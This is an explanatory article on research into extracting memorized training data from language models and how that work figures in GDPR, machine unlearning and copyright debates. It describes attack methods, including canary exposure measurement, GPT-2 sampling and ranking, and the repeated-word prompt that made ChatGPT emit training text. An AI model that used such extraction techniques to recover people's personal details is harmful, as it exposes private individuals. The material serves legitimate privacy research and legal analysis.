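# How Úlfar Erlingsson's work on extracting training data was used in debates over data protection, unlearning and copyright

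## The two studies and what they measured

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, so it can continue a text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Developers train the model on a large body of writing, which sets its weights, or parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Ideally, the weights capture what many documents have in common, such as grammar, usage and widely repeated facts. But models also reproduce some training text word for word, occasionally text found in only one document. Computer scientists use the term "extraction" for recovering such text by querying the trained model.

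Úlfar Erlingsson, a computer security researcher, co-wrote two security papers that showed how models memorize training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted random secrets in training data and measured how firmly models retained them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The Hamburg data protection regulator has since cited this research on whether a model contains personal data, and a Munich court has cited it in a copyright case. Computer scientists have also used the 2018 measure to test whether a model has really lost data that someone wanted deleted.

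### Erlingsson's part in the work

Nicholas Carlini is the first author of both papers. Erlingsson worked at Google Brain, an AI research group, for the first and at Apple for the second. According to the contribution statement at the end of the GPT-2 paper, he was one of six people who proposed the research question and framed the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. He also advised on the security goals, with Alina Oprea and Dawn Song, and helped write and edit the text. The statement credits Colin Raffel, Florian Tramèr, Matthew Jagielski and Carlini with the definitions of memorization, which matter most to the later legal arguments.

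Erlingsson's own public remarks on the subject are technical. Radebaugh and Erlingsson (2019), in *Introducing TensorFlow Privacy*, announced a free Google software library for training models with privacy protection, and wrote that a model's parameters should ideally encode "general patterns rather than facts about specific training examples". He also acknowledged a drawback, telling The Verge in a remark reproduced in the blog post *TensorFlow Differential Privacy* that masking unusual data "can sometimes remove relevant or interesting data". By the time of a podcast interview, SADA's *How to Jump into the Cloud Security Space* (2022), he had moved to a cloud security company, and he mentioned his time in charge of privacy technologies at Apple only in passing. A limited search found no public statement by him on the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), on removing data from trained models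 or on copyright, and the legal positions based on the two papers are other people's.

### Canaries and exposure

Any language model has to retain something of its training text, if only to learn spelling. Carlini and colleagues used the term unintended memorization only for retaining text that does not help the model at its task, such as one person's credit card number in a model meant to complete other people's sentences. The raw probability that a model gives to such text is a poor measure of memorization, because a natural-sounding phrase can get a high probability even if it never appeared in training. They therefore compared a secret's probability only with those of other secrets of the same form.

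They fixed a format, for instance "The random number is" followed by nine digits, drew the digits at random and added the finished sentence to the training data. The planted sentence is the canary, after the birds that miners took underground. When training was over they computed the probability that the model gave to the canary and to every other sentence of that format, and sorted the list. The canary's place in the list is its rank, and its exposure follows from the rank:

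exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank)

In the paper's worked example, the canary was "The random number is 281265017". Nine free digits allow 10⁹ sentences, and log₂ of 10⁹ is about 29.9. The canary ranked first in the model's list, and log₂ of 1 is zero, so its exposure was about 29.9 bits (rounded to 30 in the paper), the highest score possible in that format. Second place would have given 28.9. A place in the middle of the list gives 1, the median score for a sequence nobody planted. Guessing the number without the model would take 500 million attempts on average, compared with one for someone working down the model's list. The second-ranked number, 281265117, was wrong in a single digit, and the model rated the true canary about fifteen times more likely.

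The maximum exposure score depends on the number of possibilities, so 30 bits means complete memorization of a nine-digit number but falls well short of that for a sixteen-digit card number, where the maximum is about 53 bits. Because ranking a billion sentences is slow, "The Secret Sharer" usually estimates exposure by fitting a curve to a sample of them, which is why some of its scores exceed the theoretical maximum.

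High exposure also doesn't mean that a user will see the secret. In the example, the model's most likely next character after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary begins with 2, so a user who accepted the top suggestion would have missed it. Extracting the number took a search adapted from Dijkstra's algorithm, which keeps many partial sentences and repeatedly extends the most likely one until it produces complete sentences. The search needed about 100,000 queries, compared with a billion for brute force. Across models that had memorized a nine-digit canary to different degrees, it always worked above an exposure of 33 and never below 31, which is evidence that exposure reflects whether a secret can be extracted.

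### What the first paper found

The plainest demonstration used a tiny model, with about 600,000 parameters, trained on 5 megabytes of financial news. The researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to the news. When they later typed the start of that sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number. They had stopped training when the model did best on text it had not seen, so the usual explanation, training for too long, did not apply. In a separate run on a twentieth of the news text, the exposure of the inserted sentence (the "canary"), a measure of how strongly the model had memorized it, rose as the model improved on unseen text, and both peaked at the tenth pass through the data.

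Because planted secrets are artificial, *The Secret Sharer* also tests its result on real ones from the Enron corpus, a collection of several hundred thousand emails that a US regulator released after investigating the company. Some of the senders had typed card numbers and social security numbers into their messages. The researchers trained a separate model on the mail of each sender who had disclosed at least one such secret. Of the ten secrets the paper lists, their search recovered three: two credit card numbers and one social security number. The setting favoured an attacker, because each model was trained on a few megabytes of one person's mail, and the search required knowing the secret's format and the words around it, as well as full access to the model's probabilities. The paper calls the algorithm ill-suited to real attacks.

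"The Secret Sharer" also tested Smart Compose, Google's commercial tool for completing sentences in email, which the company trained on the messages of millions of users. Erlingsson and his colleagues planted canaries of five or seven random words, between one and 10,000 times each, among a billion word sequences. Rare canaries left no measurable trace. Even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only 10, which made the canary about a thousand times likelier than a comparable phrase but still far too unlikely for their search to find. Google used such measurements to set limits on how much the model could draw from any small group of users. Lawyers can cite the paper as evidence that models memorize secrets, but it also reports that none of the planted secrets could be extracted from this large production model.

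They then tried to prevent the effect in the small news model. Three standard techniques against overtraining failed: penalising large weights, randomly switching off units during training, and storing the weights at lower precision. Filtering secrets out of the data beforehand helps, but no filter catches every format and typing error. Only differential privacy removed the effect. This is a way of training under a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result. A training procedure A meets the limit if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outcomes,

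Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where small values of ε and δ mean strong protection. In practice the procedure caps the effect of each example on the weights and adds random noise. The canary's exposure fell from 31 to between 1.1 and 3.6 in the seven models trained this way, even where ε was so large that the formula guaranteed nothing useful. The cost was slower training, by a factor of 10 to 100, and somewhat worse prediction.

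That remedy fits email better than the open web, because an email provider knows which messages belong to which user. On the web, a person's name and telephone number may appear on several pages, and Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was therefore unclear what the protected "record" should be.

### Extraction from GPT-2

By 2020 many researchers thought that large models, unlike earlier ones, memorized little of their training data, because developers trained them on enormous datasets for only a few passes and they performed almost as well on new text as on old. The GPT-2 paper quotes a submission by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to the US Patent and Trademark Office, which described the copying of any given work as "at most, *de minimis*", a legal term for too little to matter. Carlini and colleagues treated this as a factual prediction and tested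 it, without offering a view on copyright law.

The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, going over the data about twelve times. The researchers chose it partly because the model and the web pages were already public, which limited the harm the study could do.

The researchers produced three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). For the first set, they gave the model only a marker for the start of a text. For the second, they made its first choices more random to produce less common openings. For the third, they began each sample with five to ten tokens from other web pages. They then looked for samples to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability. One ranking measure used the probability of the whole sample, and another used the most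 predictable stretch of 50 tokens. The other four compared GPT-2's score with that of a small version of GPT-2, that of a medium version, the text's size after ordinary file compression, or GPT-2's own score for the same text in lower case. A passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but that a compression program cannot shorten much is probably one the model has memorized.

The three sets of samples and six ranking measures gave eighteen combinations, and the researchers took 100 samples from the top of each, 1,800 in all. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI then checked the samples against the training data. These checks confirmed 604 distinct memorized passages. The success rate, 33.5 per cent overall and 67 per cent for the best combination, measures how well the ranking picked out memorized text. It is a poor measure of how often GPT-2 recites its training data. The 604 passages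 are about 0.1 per cent of all 600,000 samples, and that is a minimum because nobody checked the rest.

Most of the 604 samples were texts such as news items, log files and licences. Forty-six contained the names of individuals, not counting people in news stories, and 32 contained contact details, 16 for businesses and 16 for private individuals. A sample could count in several categories, so these figures cannot be added up to give the number of people affected. All of the text came from the public web, though some of it had since disappeared from its original pages. In a few samples GPT-2 joined unrelated fragments, and in one it attributed a real murder to a man who was the victim of a different crime.

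"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" introduced k-eidetic memorization ("eidetic" as in photographic memory) to grade the extracted strings. A string is k-eidetic memorized if it can be extracted and occurs in at most k training documents, so a lower k is more troubling. But k doesn't count repetitions within a document. One of the paper's most striking examples is a string of 87 random characters with k = 1, which appeared ten times in a single document. Training made twelve passes over the data, so the model was shown the string about 120 times, not once.

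A further test separated the effects of model size and repetition. One training document contained many Reddit links in the same format, some repeated far more often than others. The researchers gave three sizes of GPT-2 the common beginning of these links, generated 10,000 continuations from each and looked for exact matches. For links that a model had missed, they added the six random characters that identify each link and searched more thoroughly. The paper lists thirteen links, which occurred between 8 and 359 times.

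| GPT-2 version | Parameters | Links produced from the common beginning | Further links produced with the six characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1.5 billion | 10 | 0 |
| Medium | 345 million | 4 | 4 |
| Small | 117 million | 0 | 1 |

The largest model produced every link that occurred 33 times or more and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The small model produced only the link that occurred 359 times, and only with help, so model size clearly mattered. The figure of 33 comes from one document and one kind of string, and the 87-character example shows that ten occurrences could be enough, so the figure deserves less weight than it sometimes gets.

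These results date from 2018 to 2020 and come from models that are now old. The first paper dealt mainly with recurrent networks, which transformers had already replaced by the time of the second, and GPT-2 is very small by present standards. The two papers prove that extraction can happen and identify conditions that make it more likely, but they do not give a rate of extraction for any current system. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the amount of memorization as a matter of debate.

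### What it means for a model to "know" a string

The GPT-2 paper bases its count on a definition that refers only to the model's behaviour. A model "knows" a string if someone can extract the string by interacting with the model. More exactly, there must be some opening text, or prefix, after which the string is the model's most likely continuation of that length. Finding the single most likely continuation is impractical for long strings, so the paper uses the output of ordinary text-generation methods instead.

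The definition is too broad, as the paper notes in a footnote. Many models will repeat a sentence when asked, so under this definition they would "know" any sentence at all. Banning exact repetition does not help, since one can ask for the sentence in lower case instead. The study avoided the problem by using only short prefixes. The strength of an extraction as evidence therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the output. If a model produces a random 128-bit identifier after a few ordinary words, the identifier cannot have come from those words or, realistically, from chance, so training must have left it in the weights in some form.

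The experiments could not show what form memorized text takes inside a model, because the attacks in both papers used only the model's outputs and probabilities and never examined its weights. The outputs also varied a good deal with the prompt. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, and "pi is 3.14159" with 799. When prompted with scraps of web text, it produced 273 memorized passages. It did not reliably reproduce any of them from the same scrap, but it did reliably reproduce nearly all of them when the prompt contained all the text that had preceded the passage. Writing such a prompt requires already having a good part of the document.

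One experiment in *The Secret Sharer* bears on whether a model stores its training data. The small news model's weights took up 2.4 megabytes and the compressed news text only 1.7, so in principle the model had room for all of it. The researchers reduced each weight from 32 bits to 8, which shrank the model to about 0.6 megabytes. It predicted text almost as well as before and still ranked the canary first. They concluded that the model was not storing a complete copy of its training data, although it had clearly retained the canary's random number. They also noted that extraction remains difficult even for someone who has the weights, because the text cannot be read directly from the file and has to be found by running the model and searching its outputs.

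## Whether a trained model contains personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Whether someone is identifiable depends partly on how much effort it would take to identify them. Under Recital 26, in the regulation's preamble, a court or regulator has to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or by anyone else. If no such means would identify the person, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

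The Court of Justice of the EU worked out the limits of this test in 2016 in case C-582/14, *Breyer*, about the IP addresses that German federal websites logged from their visitors. The government could not identify a visitor from an address, but the visitor's internet provider could. The Court held that the address was personal data for the government too if the government had legal means of getting the name. Under paragraph 46, a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant.

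If a model's weights are personal data, then storing, sharing or running the model counts as processing personal data and needs a legal basis. Three Tübingen researchers set out the consequences in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. People could demand access to their data in the model, or demand that it be corrected or deleted. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to 20 million euros or, for a company, 4 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The researchers suggest that a controller could answer an access request by prompting the model for what it contains about the person, and they cite the GPT-2 study for this technique. They cite "The Secret Sharer" as evidence that models memorize.

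Before the GPT-2 study, Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in "Algorithms that remember" (2018) that some models might count as personal data because they are vulnerable to model inversion, which reconstructs features of the training data, or membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in it. They compared such models to pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names but someone with the right additional information can still identify people. The GPT-2 study gave lawyers a simpler example, a model that writes out a private person's name and contact details.

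### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information took the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which concludes that language models store no personal data. On this view, data protection law does not apply to storing a model, people's rights cover only the inputs and outputs of the system built around it, and unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful. Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar view in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions drawn from personal data but not the data itself.

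The Hamburg commissioner's argument starts from tokens, the pieces into which software splits a text. In the commissioner's example, "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller lied"), the name becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model treats "ller" as more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would give "Mühe" (effort), but it has no entry for Mia Müller. The IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers that the Court of Justice has dealt with all point to a particular person or that person's property, but a fragment like "ller" does not. On this view, the stored information does not "relate" to a person, so it makes no difference how easily anyone could be identified.

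A single token contains no personal data, but neither does a single letter in an address book. The extraction studies recovered long sequences, such as the 87 random characters that GPT-2 reproduced, and training must have left those in the weights in some form. The same applies to a private person's telephone number if a model reliably gives it after the person's name. HmbBfDI also rejects the comparison with encryption, because no key exists that would restore the whole training set from the model. "The Secret Sharer" supports this point, but a model can contain some people's data without containing everyone's.

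*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* adds that format makes no difference under the GDPR, since a JPEG or MP3 file can be personal data even though nobody can read it directly. A model also differs from a statistical report because a user can type in someone's name and get information about them. The researchers' experiment is less persuasive. They edited the weights of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, so that it gave the US president's last name as "Macron" instead of "Trump", and concluded that personal data was stored there. They chose a president to avoid exposing a private person, but his name appears all over the training text, so the result is poor evidence about people whose details appear once or twice.

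### Coincidence and fine-tuning

HmbBfDI accepts that attackers have made models reproduce training data, but doubts this proves that the models store the data in the legal sense, partly because a model's output can match its training data by coincidence. It also describes such reproduction as a problem observed in fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular task.

The best evidence on both points comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Several of them had worked on the GPT-2 paper with Erlingsson, who was not involved in this one. They generated a billion tokens from each of seventeen models whose weights anyone can download, and counted text as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched known training data or a large collection of web text. To choose that length, they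 looked for accidental overlaps with news articles written after the datasets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure, so coincidence is not a realistic explanation for the matches they counted.

Every model produced memorized text. In the nine models whose training data was public, memorized passages made up between 0.16 and 1.44 per cent of the generated tokens. GPT-2 produced 165,628 different memorized 50-token sequences, whereas the earlier team had confirmed 604 passages by hand. The earlier count almost certainly missed most of the memorized text GPT-2 could produce, although the two figures are not directly comparable, because one long passage can contain many 50-token sequences and the later team generated more than six times as much text.

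Fine-tuning does not explain the results either, since OpenAI had released GPT-2 without it. ChatGPT had been fine-tuned for conversation, and at first it seemed to reveal much less memorized text than the other models. When Nasr and colleagues gave its gpt-3.5-turbo model random scraps of text to continue, only 0.02 per cent of the 50 million tokens it generated came from memorized passages. They then asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions it often began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. For 200 dollars in query fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

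They then tried a more natural method on the 1,000 longest passages, supplying the beginning of each and asking for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5 per cent of them. A related model without the conversational training completed 75 per cent. The researchers concluded that both models had memorized the passages during their initial training on web text, and that later fine-tuning had mostly made them harder to find without removing them.

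The evidence on personal details is a little weaker. The team examined 15,000 outputs for telephone numbers, addresses, names, birthdays and similar items, and looked these up in its web collection. It found real, memorized details in 16.9 per cent of the outputs, and the attack as a whole recovered the details of dozens of people. The team could confirm none of the details in about one in seven of the outputs that seemed to contain them, so the commissioner is right that some plausible details are invented. A common name could also match by chance, which is much less likely for a full email address. These outputs came from an attack, so the percentage does not show how often ordinary users would see such details.

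### How much effort extraction takes

The commissioner's next argument relies on paragraph 46 of *Breyer*. According to HmbBfDI, an effective attack takes expertise and time that the average user lacks. The attacker also needs the original training data to tell real details from invented ones, and developers rarely publish it. The commissioner therefore considers the effort disproportionate and says that only researchers currently make it.

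In a footnote on the 200-dollar attack, the commissioner objects that the sum covers only "the 25 million queries" and leaves out the expertise, the working time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text. The number of queries is wrong, since it comes from a separate test on a different model, but the objection is fair. Checking the outputs for the whole study took three weeks on a machine with 176 processor cores and 1.4 terabytes of memory, which is a lot for a curious individual but not very much for a company.

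It is also doubtful that the need to check outputs against training data should count. Researchers must do this to measure memorization, but a correct home address is information about the person who lives there whether or not the reader has verified it. The developer also already has the training data, and Recital 26 includes the controller's own means. Extracting the text took little expertise, but recognising it was hard. Nasr and colleagues report that several other people discovered the repeated-word trick independently in August 2023 and did not realise that the strange text was training data.

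The commissioner also cites the GPT-2 study here, quoting the heading "Memorization Can Be Hard to Discover". Under that heading, Carlini and colleagues discuss a different problem. Their results depended so heavily on the prompt that they expected better prompts to reveal more memorized text than they had counted. The passage shows that finding memorized text takes work, but it also means a developer cannot prove a model is anonymous by running a few tests and finding nothing.

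Paragraph 46 also excludes means that the law prohibits. HmbBfDI suggests that deliberately overcoming a developer's safeguards might be an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code, which covers unauthorised access to protected data, and again cites the GPT-2 study for the legal risks and ethical concerns. That study discusses the ethics of handling the personal details it uncovered, but it does not settle the question of German criminal law. Even if the commissioner is right about the offence, a developer can still test its own model, and people who download open weights do not need to bypass a provider's filters. HmbBfDI's paper aims to judge the model separately from the system around it, but many of the safeguards it relies on here are part of that system.

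### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority, noting that the national authorities had no common position, asked their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), for an opinion. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, the Board concluded that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", because information may remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form. National authorities should take the utmost account of the opinion but must still decide each case themselves.

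Under the opinion, a model is anonymous if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data, intentionally or not, by querying it. The Board takes the word "insignificant" from paragraph 46 of *Breyer*, which Hamburg also relies on. The main difference is that Hamburg treats the difficulty of extraction as a reason to think that no personal data is stored, while the Board expects the developer to show that the risk is insignificant. If the developer's documents do not show this, an authority may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance.

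The likelihood must also be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average rate of extraction is not enough. The GPT-2 results suggest that the risk varies with repetition, since the model reproduced links repeated dozens of times but not rarer ones. A person whose telephone number appears on many pages may therefore face a real risk even if the model reveals nothing about almost everyone else.

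The opinion lists evidence that authorities can consider, including the choice of training data, the use of differential privacy and the results of tests against known attacks. Passing those tests is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. A model used only inside one company may need less testing than one open to the public. Some models cannot be considered anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data from their training, such as one made to imitate a particular person's voice. The Board gives no numerical threshold, so two authorities could disagree about the same test results.

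The EDPB's opinion cites the GPT-2 study as one of six works on extraction and related attacks, alongside "Algorithms that remember", and cites the 2023 study in a separate note on inferring information from models. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* says the opinion implies that most such models must be classed as personal data, but the Board said only that a model is likely to need a thorough evaluation before anyone can call it anonymous.

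It also addressed models whose developers had used personal data unlawfully. If the data remains in the model, the effect on later use depends on the case, and another company that deploys the model should first make appropriate checks on how it was developed. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. Hamburg reaches this second conclusion for every language model, without any evaluation of the model.

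### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, followed the Board's approach in guidance published in July 2025. The CNIL asks developers to analyse and document whether their models are anonymous, which will often mean testing whether attacks can extract personal data from them. It also accepts that a system built on a model that is not anonymous may fall outside the GDPR if measures such as filters make the chance of extracting personal data insignificant, although these measures do not make the model itself anonymous.

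Germany's federal data protection commissioner opened a public consultation that same month, stating in the announcement that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025). D64 (2025), a civil society association, replied that providers cannot prove that people are unidentifiable, so their models must be treated as processing personal data. The internet industry association eco compared using a trained model to using anonymised data, arguing that the model's outputs contain no personal information. As a general statement, that claim about outputs is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study.

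Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) presented the results for the federal commissioner in January 2026, in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. Of the 30 submissions, a sixth held that language models are never anonymous, a sixth that they always are, and two thirds that it depends on the risk. Bortnikov and Gosten note that the "always anonymous" position contradicts the Board's opinion. Respondents also disagreed about the facts, with 37 per cent considering the risk of extraction real or high and 27 per cent considering it low. More than half of the submissions came from business, so the figures reflect the views of those who replied. Bortnikov and Gosten cite later work by Carlini and Nasr on memorization, but neither of Erlingsson's papers.

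The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, including Hamburg's, has listed the processing of data memorized in AI models as a possible subject for new legislation. Such a rule would have little purpose if models could never contain personal data.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice considered comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors that the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had sent to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that such pseudonymised data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the writers. This weakens the argument that a model is always personal data because it resembles pseudonymised data, and a company that receives a model from someone else could try to rely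 on the ruling. The ruling would be of little help where the model outputs a full name beside a telephone number, because the reader then needs no key to identify the person.

In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed going further as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. As White explained in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, a new Article 4(1) would have established that data is not necessarily personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. A company unable to extract anything from a model would then have had a stronger case that the GDPR did not apply to it. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change, as did the member states. The member states' position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital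 rulebook* (2026), kept the existing definition of personal data and added text on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before the three institutions could begin negotiating.

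## Erasure requests and machine unlearning

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can in certain cases require a company to delete their personal data. Deleting an entry from a database is simple, but a language model has no entry to delete. Its weights result from a long series of small adjustments, each building on the ones before. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data.

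Papers on unlearning often cite Erlingsson's work to explain why unlearning is needed. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) begins with the text extracted from GPT-2 and states in the next paragraph that developers must delete personal information from their models on request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) cites "The Secret Sharer" more cautiously, only for the premise that models "potentially memorize training data".

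In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) wrongly state that Carlini and colleagues found credit card numbers from personal emails in Google's text completion system, a product with millions of users. Carlini's team recovered card numbers only from small models of their own, and failed to extract even their own planted text from Google's system.

### From extraction to erasure

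These papers rely on the following argument. A model can return a person's data, so it must hold that data. People have a right to have the data a company holds about them deleted. Deleting the source file does not change the model, so the company has to change the model itself. Each step of this argument is open to some objection.

Extraction studies show that models output some people's data, but they don't establish whether a model retains the data of a particular person who requests erasure. Most training text never appeared in the researchers' samples. A company can prompt its model for the person's details, but the model may still contain them even if it doesn't output them.

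A model can also output data that it does not store. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may produce a particular telephone number because it has learned what telephone numbers look like. It might also correctly guess someone's health status from details in a prompt and training data about similar people. This is a better objection than Hamburg's argument from tokens, but it applies only to facts that a model could guess, not to a long random string.

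The legal case for unlearning is less certain than the computer scientists' papers suggest. Article 17 has exceptions, including for some research and some uses in the public interest. Bogen and colleagues, who include several law professors, note that machine learning researchers often read the article as covering trained models, but say this is "still very much up for debate". They consider it extreme to delete a whole model, trained on the data of thousands of people or more, because one person asked. In HmbBfDI's view, erasure requests can apply only to a system's inputs and outputs, not to the model.

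Deleting the source file doesn't change a model already trained on it, but it does keep the data out of the next model. A company could collect erasure requests and deal with them all whenever it retrains, though people would continue to use the old model until then.

Finally, a company can leave the model unchanged and filter its output. HmbBfDI recommends filters against the extraction of personal data, in addition to the developer's own safeguards. Filters are cheap and take effect immediately, but they hide the text without removing it from the model. A filter also needs information about what to block. Bogen and colleagues make this point about a filter for pictures of Spiderman. The problem is more awkward with a private telephone number, because the company would have to keep some record of the number it was asked to delete. They conclude that filtering would probably not satisfy a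 law that explicitly required removal, though it might satisfy one about what users see.

### Exact unlearning

The surest method is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning by this standard: it succeeds if training on all the data and then unlearning a record gives exactly the same probability distribution over models as training without the record. The definition uses a distribution because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different weights.

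Differential privacy, the only defence that worked in "The Secret Sharer", does not meet this definition, because it still allows each record some influence on the model. Eliminating that influence would require setting ε to zero, and the model could then learn nothing from the data.

Because retraining a large model takes so much computation, Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method that needs less, called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". Suppose a company has 100,000 records. It divides them into 20 shards of 5,000 and trains a separate model on each, without sharing information between the models. To answer a question, it combines the answers of all 20, for instance by majority vote. If someone asks the company to delete one record, it retrains only the model for that record's shard, on 4,999 records instead of 99,999, which is about a twentieth of the work.

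Slices reduce the work further. The company divides each shard into, say, 50 slices of 100 records, adds them to the training one by one, and saves the weights before each addition. To delete a record, it can then restart from the weights saved just before that record's slice was added. According to the paper, using R slices reduces the work by a factor of at most (R + 1)/2, which is 25.5 here and applies only if the record was in the last slice. Under the paper's assumptions, the average factor over all positions is about 1.5. For a typical single request, the company would therefore do about a thirtieth of the work of full retraining.

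The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If K requests fall at random on S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K). For 20 shards this gives:

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 60 | 19 |
| 150 | 20 |

Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that SISA's sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard. One request can also affect many shards if, as Warnecke and colleagues suggest, thousands of posts contain the same leaked home address. Repeated text was the easiest to extract from GPT-2, so SISA saves the least time on some of the data most likely to leak.

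In the experiments, splitting the data into 20 shards of 50 slices each made unlearning 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight requests on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the method was 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a model trained on public data reduced the accuracy loss on a similar task to between one and four points, but the method can then remove only data added after that initial training.

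All of these models sort inputs into categories, which makes voting easy. Warnecke and colleagues tried sharding on a model that writes text and found it unsuitable, because each sub-model produced a different sequence of characters and combining these by vote gave poor predictions. A company must also build the shards in from the start, and Bogen and colleagues note that it can't apply such a method afterwards to an existing model like Llama 3. Research on SISA continues, but *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still deals with image classifiers.

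### Approximate unlearning

Most work on language models instead adjusts the weights of the existing model. Jang and colleagues reverse the training. Normally, training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for a passage of tokens x₁ to x_T is

loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

A language model's loss on a passage is small when the model gives each token a high probability after the tokens before it. To unlearn the passage, a developer can change the weights so that the loss rises, which is called gradient ascent. This takes only a few updates, but the developer needs to know exactly which text to remove.

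They tested this on GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, using 200-token passages known to be fairly easy to extract. The larger models lost little or no performance on 13 language tasks. Removing many passages at once damaged the models considerably, but the researchers reduced the damage by removing the passages in smaller groups. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) reports cases where gradient ascent could not unlearn the data without ruining the model, and attributes this to the effect on similar data.

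Warnecke and colleagues estimate how the weights would have differed if the training data had contained other text in place of the secret, and then apply that difference in a single update. For simple models, they can prove a limit on how far the updated model differs from a retrained one. They have no such proof for neural networks, so for language models they have to test whether the secret is gone.

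### Canaries and extraction as tests of deletion

The two extraction papers supplied much of the method for such tests. A researcher plants a canary in the training data, measures its exposure in the trained model, applies the unlearning method and measures the exposure again. *Learn to Forget* (2020) tracked the average exposure of 100 canaries in this way. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) uses the change in exposure to test language models because no mathematical guarantee of removal exists for them.

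Warnecke and colleagues trained a small network on *Alice in Wonderland* with repeated copies of the sentence "My telephone number is … said Alice", using numbers of 5 to 20 digits. The average exposure was between 43 and 109 before unlearning. (These are estimates, so some exceed the theoretical maximum.) It fell to zero after retraining or SISA, since the number was no longer in the data. It also fell to practically zero after the team's own updates, the faster of which took about a thousandth of the time of retraining. Fine-tuning the model on corrected text left average exposures of 31 to 57, with very large differences between runs. The fine-tuned model was as accurate as a retrained one, so it would have passed a test of performance alone.

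Jang and colleagues test directly whether a target passage can be extracted. They give the model openings of different lengths from the passage and measure how much the model's continuation overlaps with the real one. They also measure how often the model's first choice for the next token is correct. They regard the passage as forgotten when both scores are no higher than the average for text the model never saw.

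These tests can show that unlearning has failed, but passing them does not prove that it worked. Warnecke and colleagues write that exposure near zero makes extraction impossible. Carlini and colleagues did not go that far in the original study, noting that an attacker may have better strategies than trying secrets in the order the model ranks them. Measuring exposure also requires a set of equivalent alternatives, which is easy to define for a telephone number but much harder for a paragraph about someone's divorce.

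Whether an extraction attempt fails also depends on the prompts. GPT-2 continued pi for 25 digits after one prompt and for 799 after another. ChatGPT rarely output memorized text until researchers asked it to repeat a word forever. An earlier deletion test using ordinary prompts might have suggested that fine-tuning had removed text that was still recoverable.

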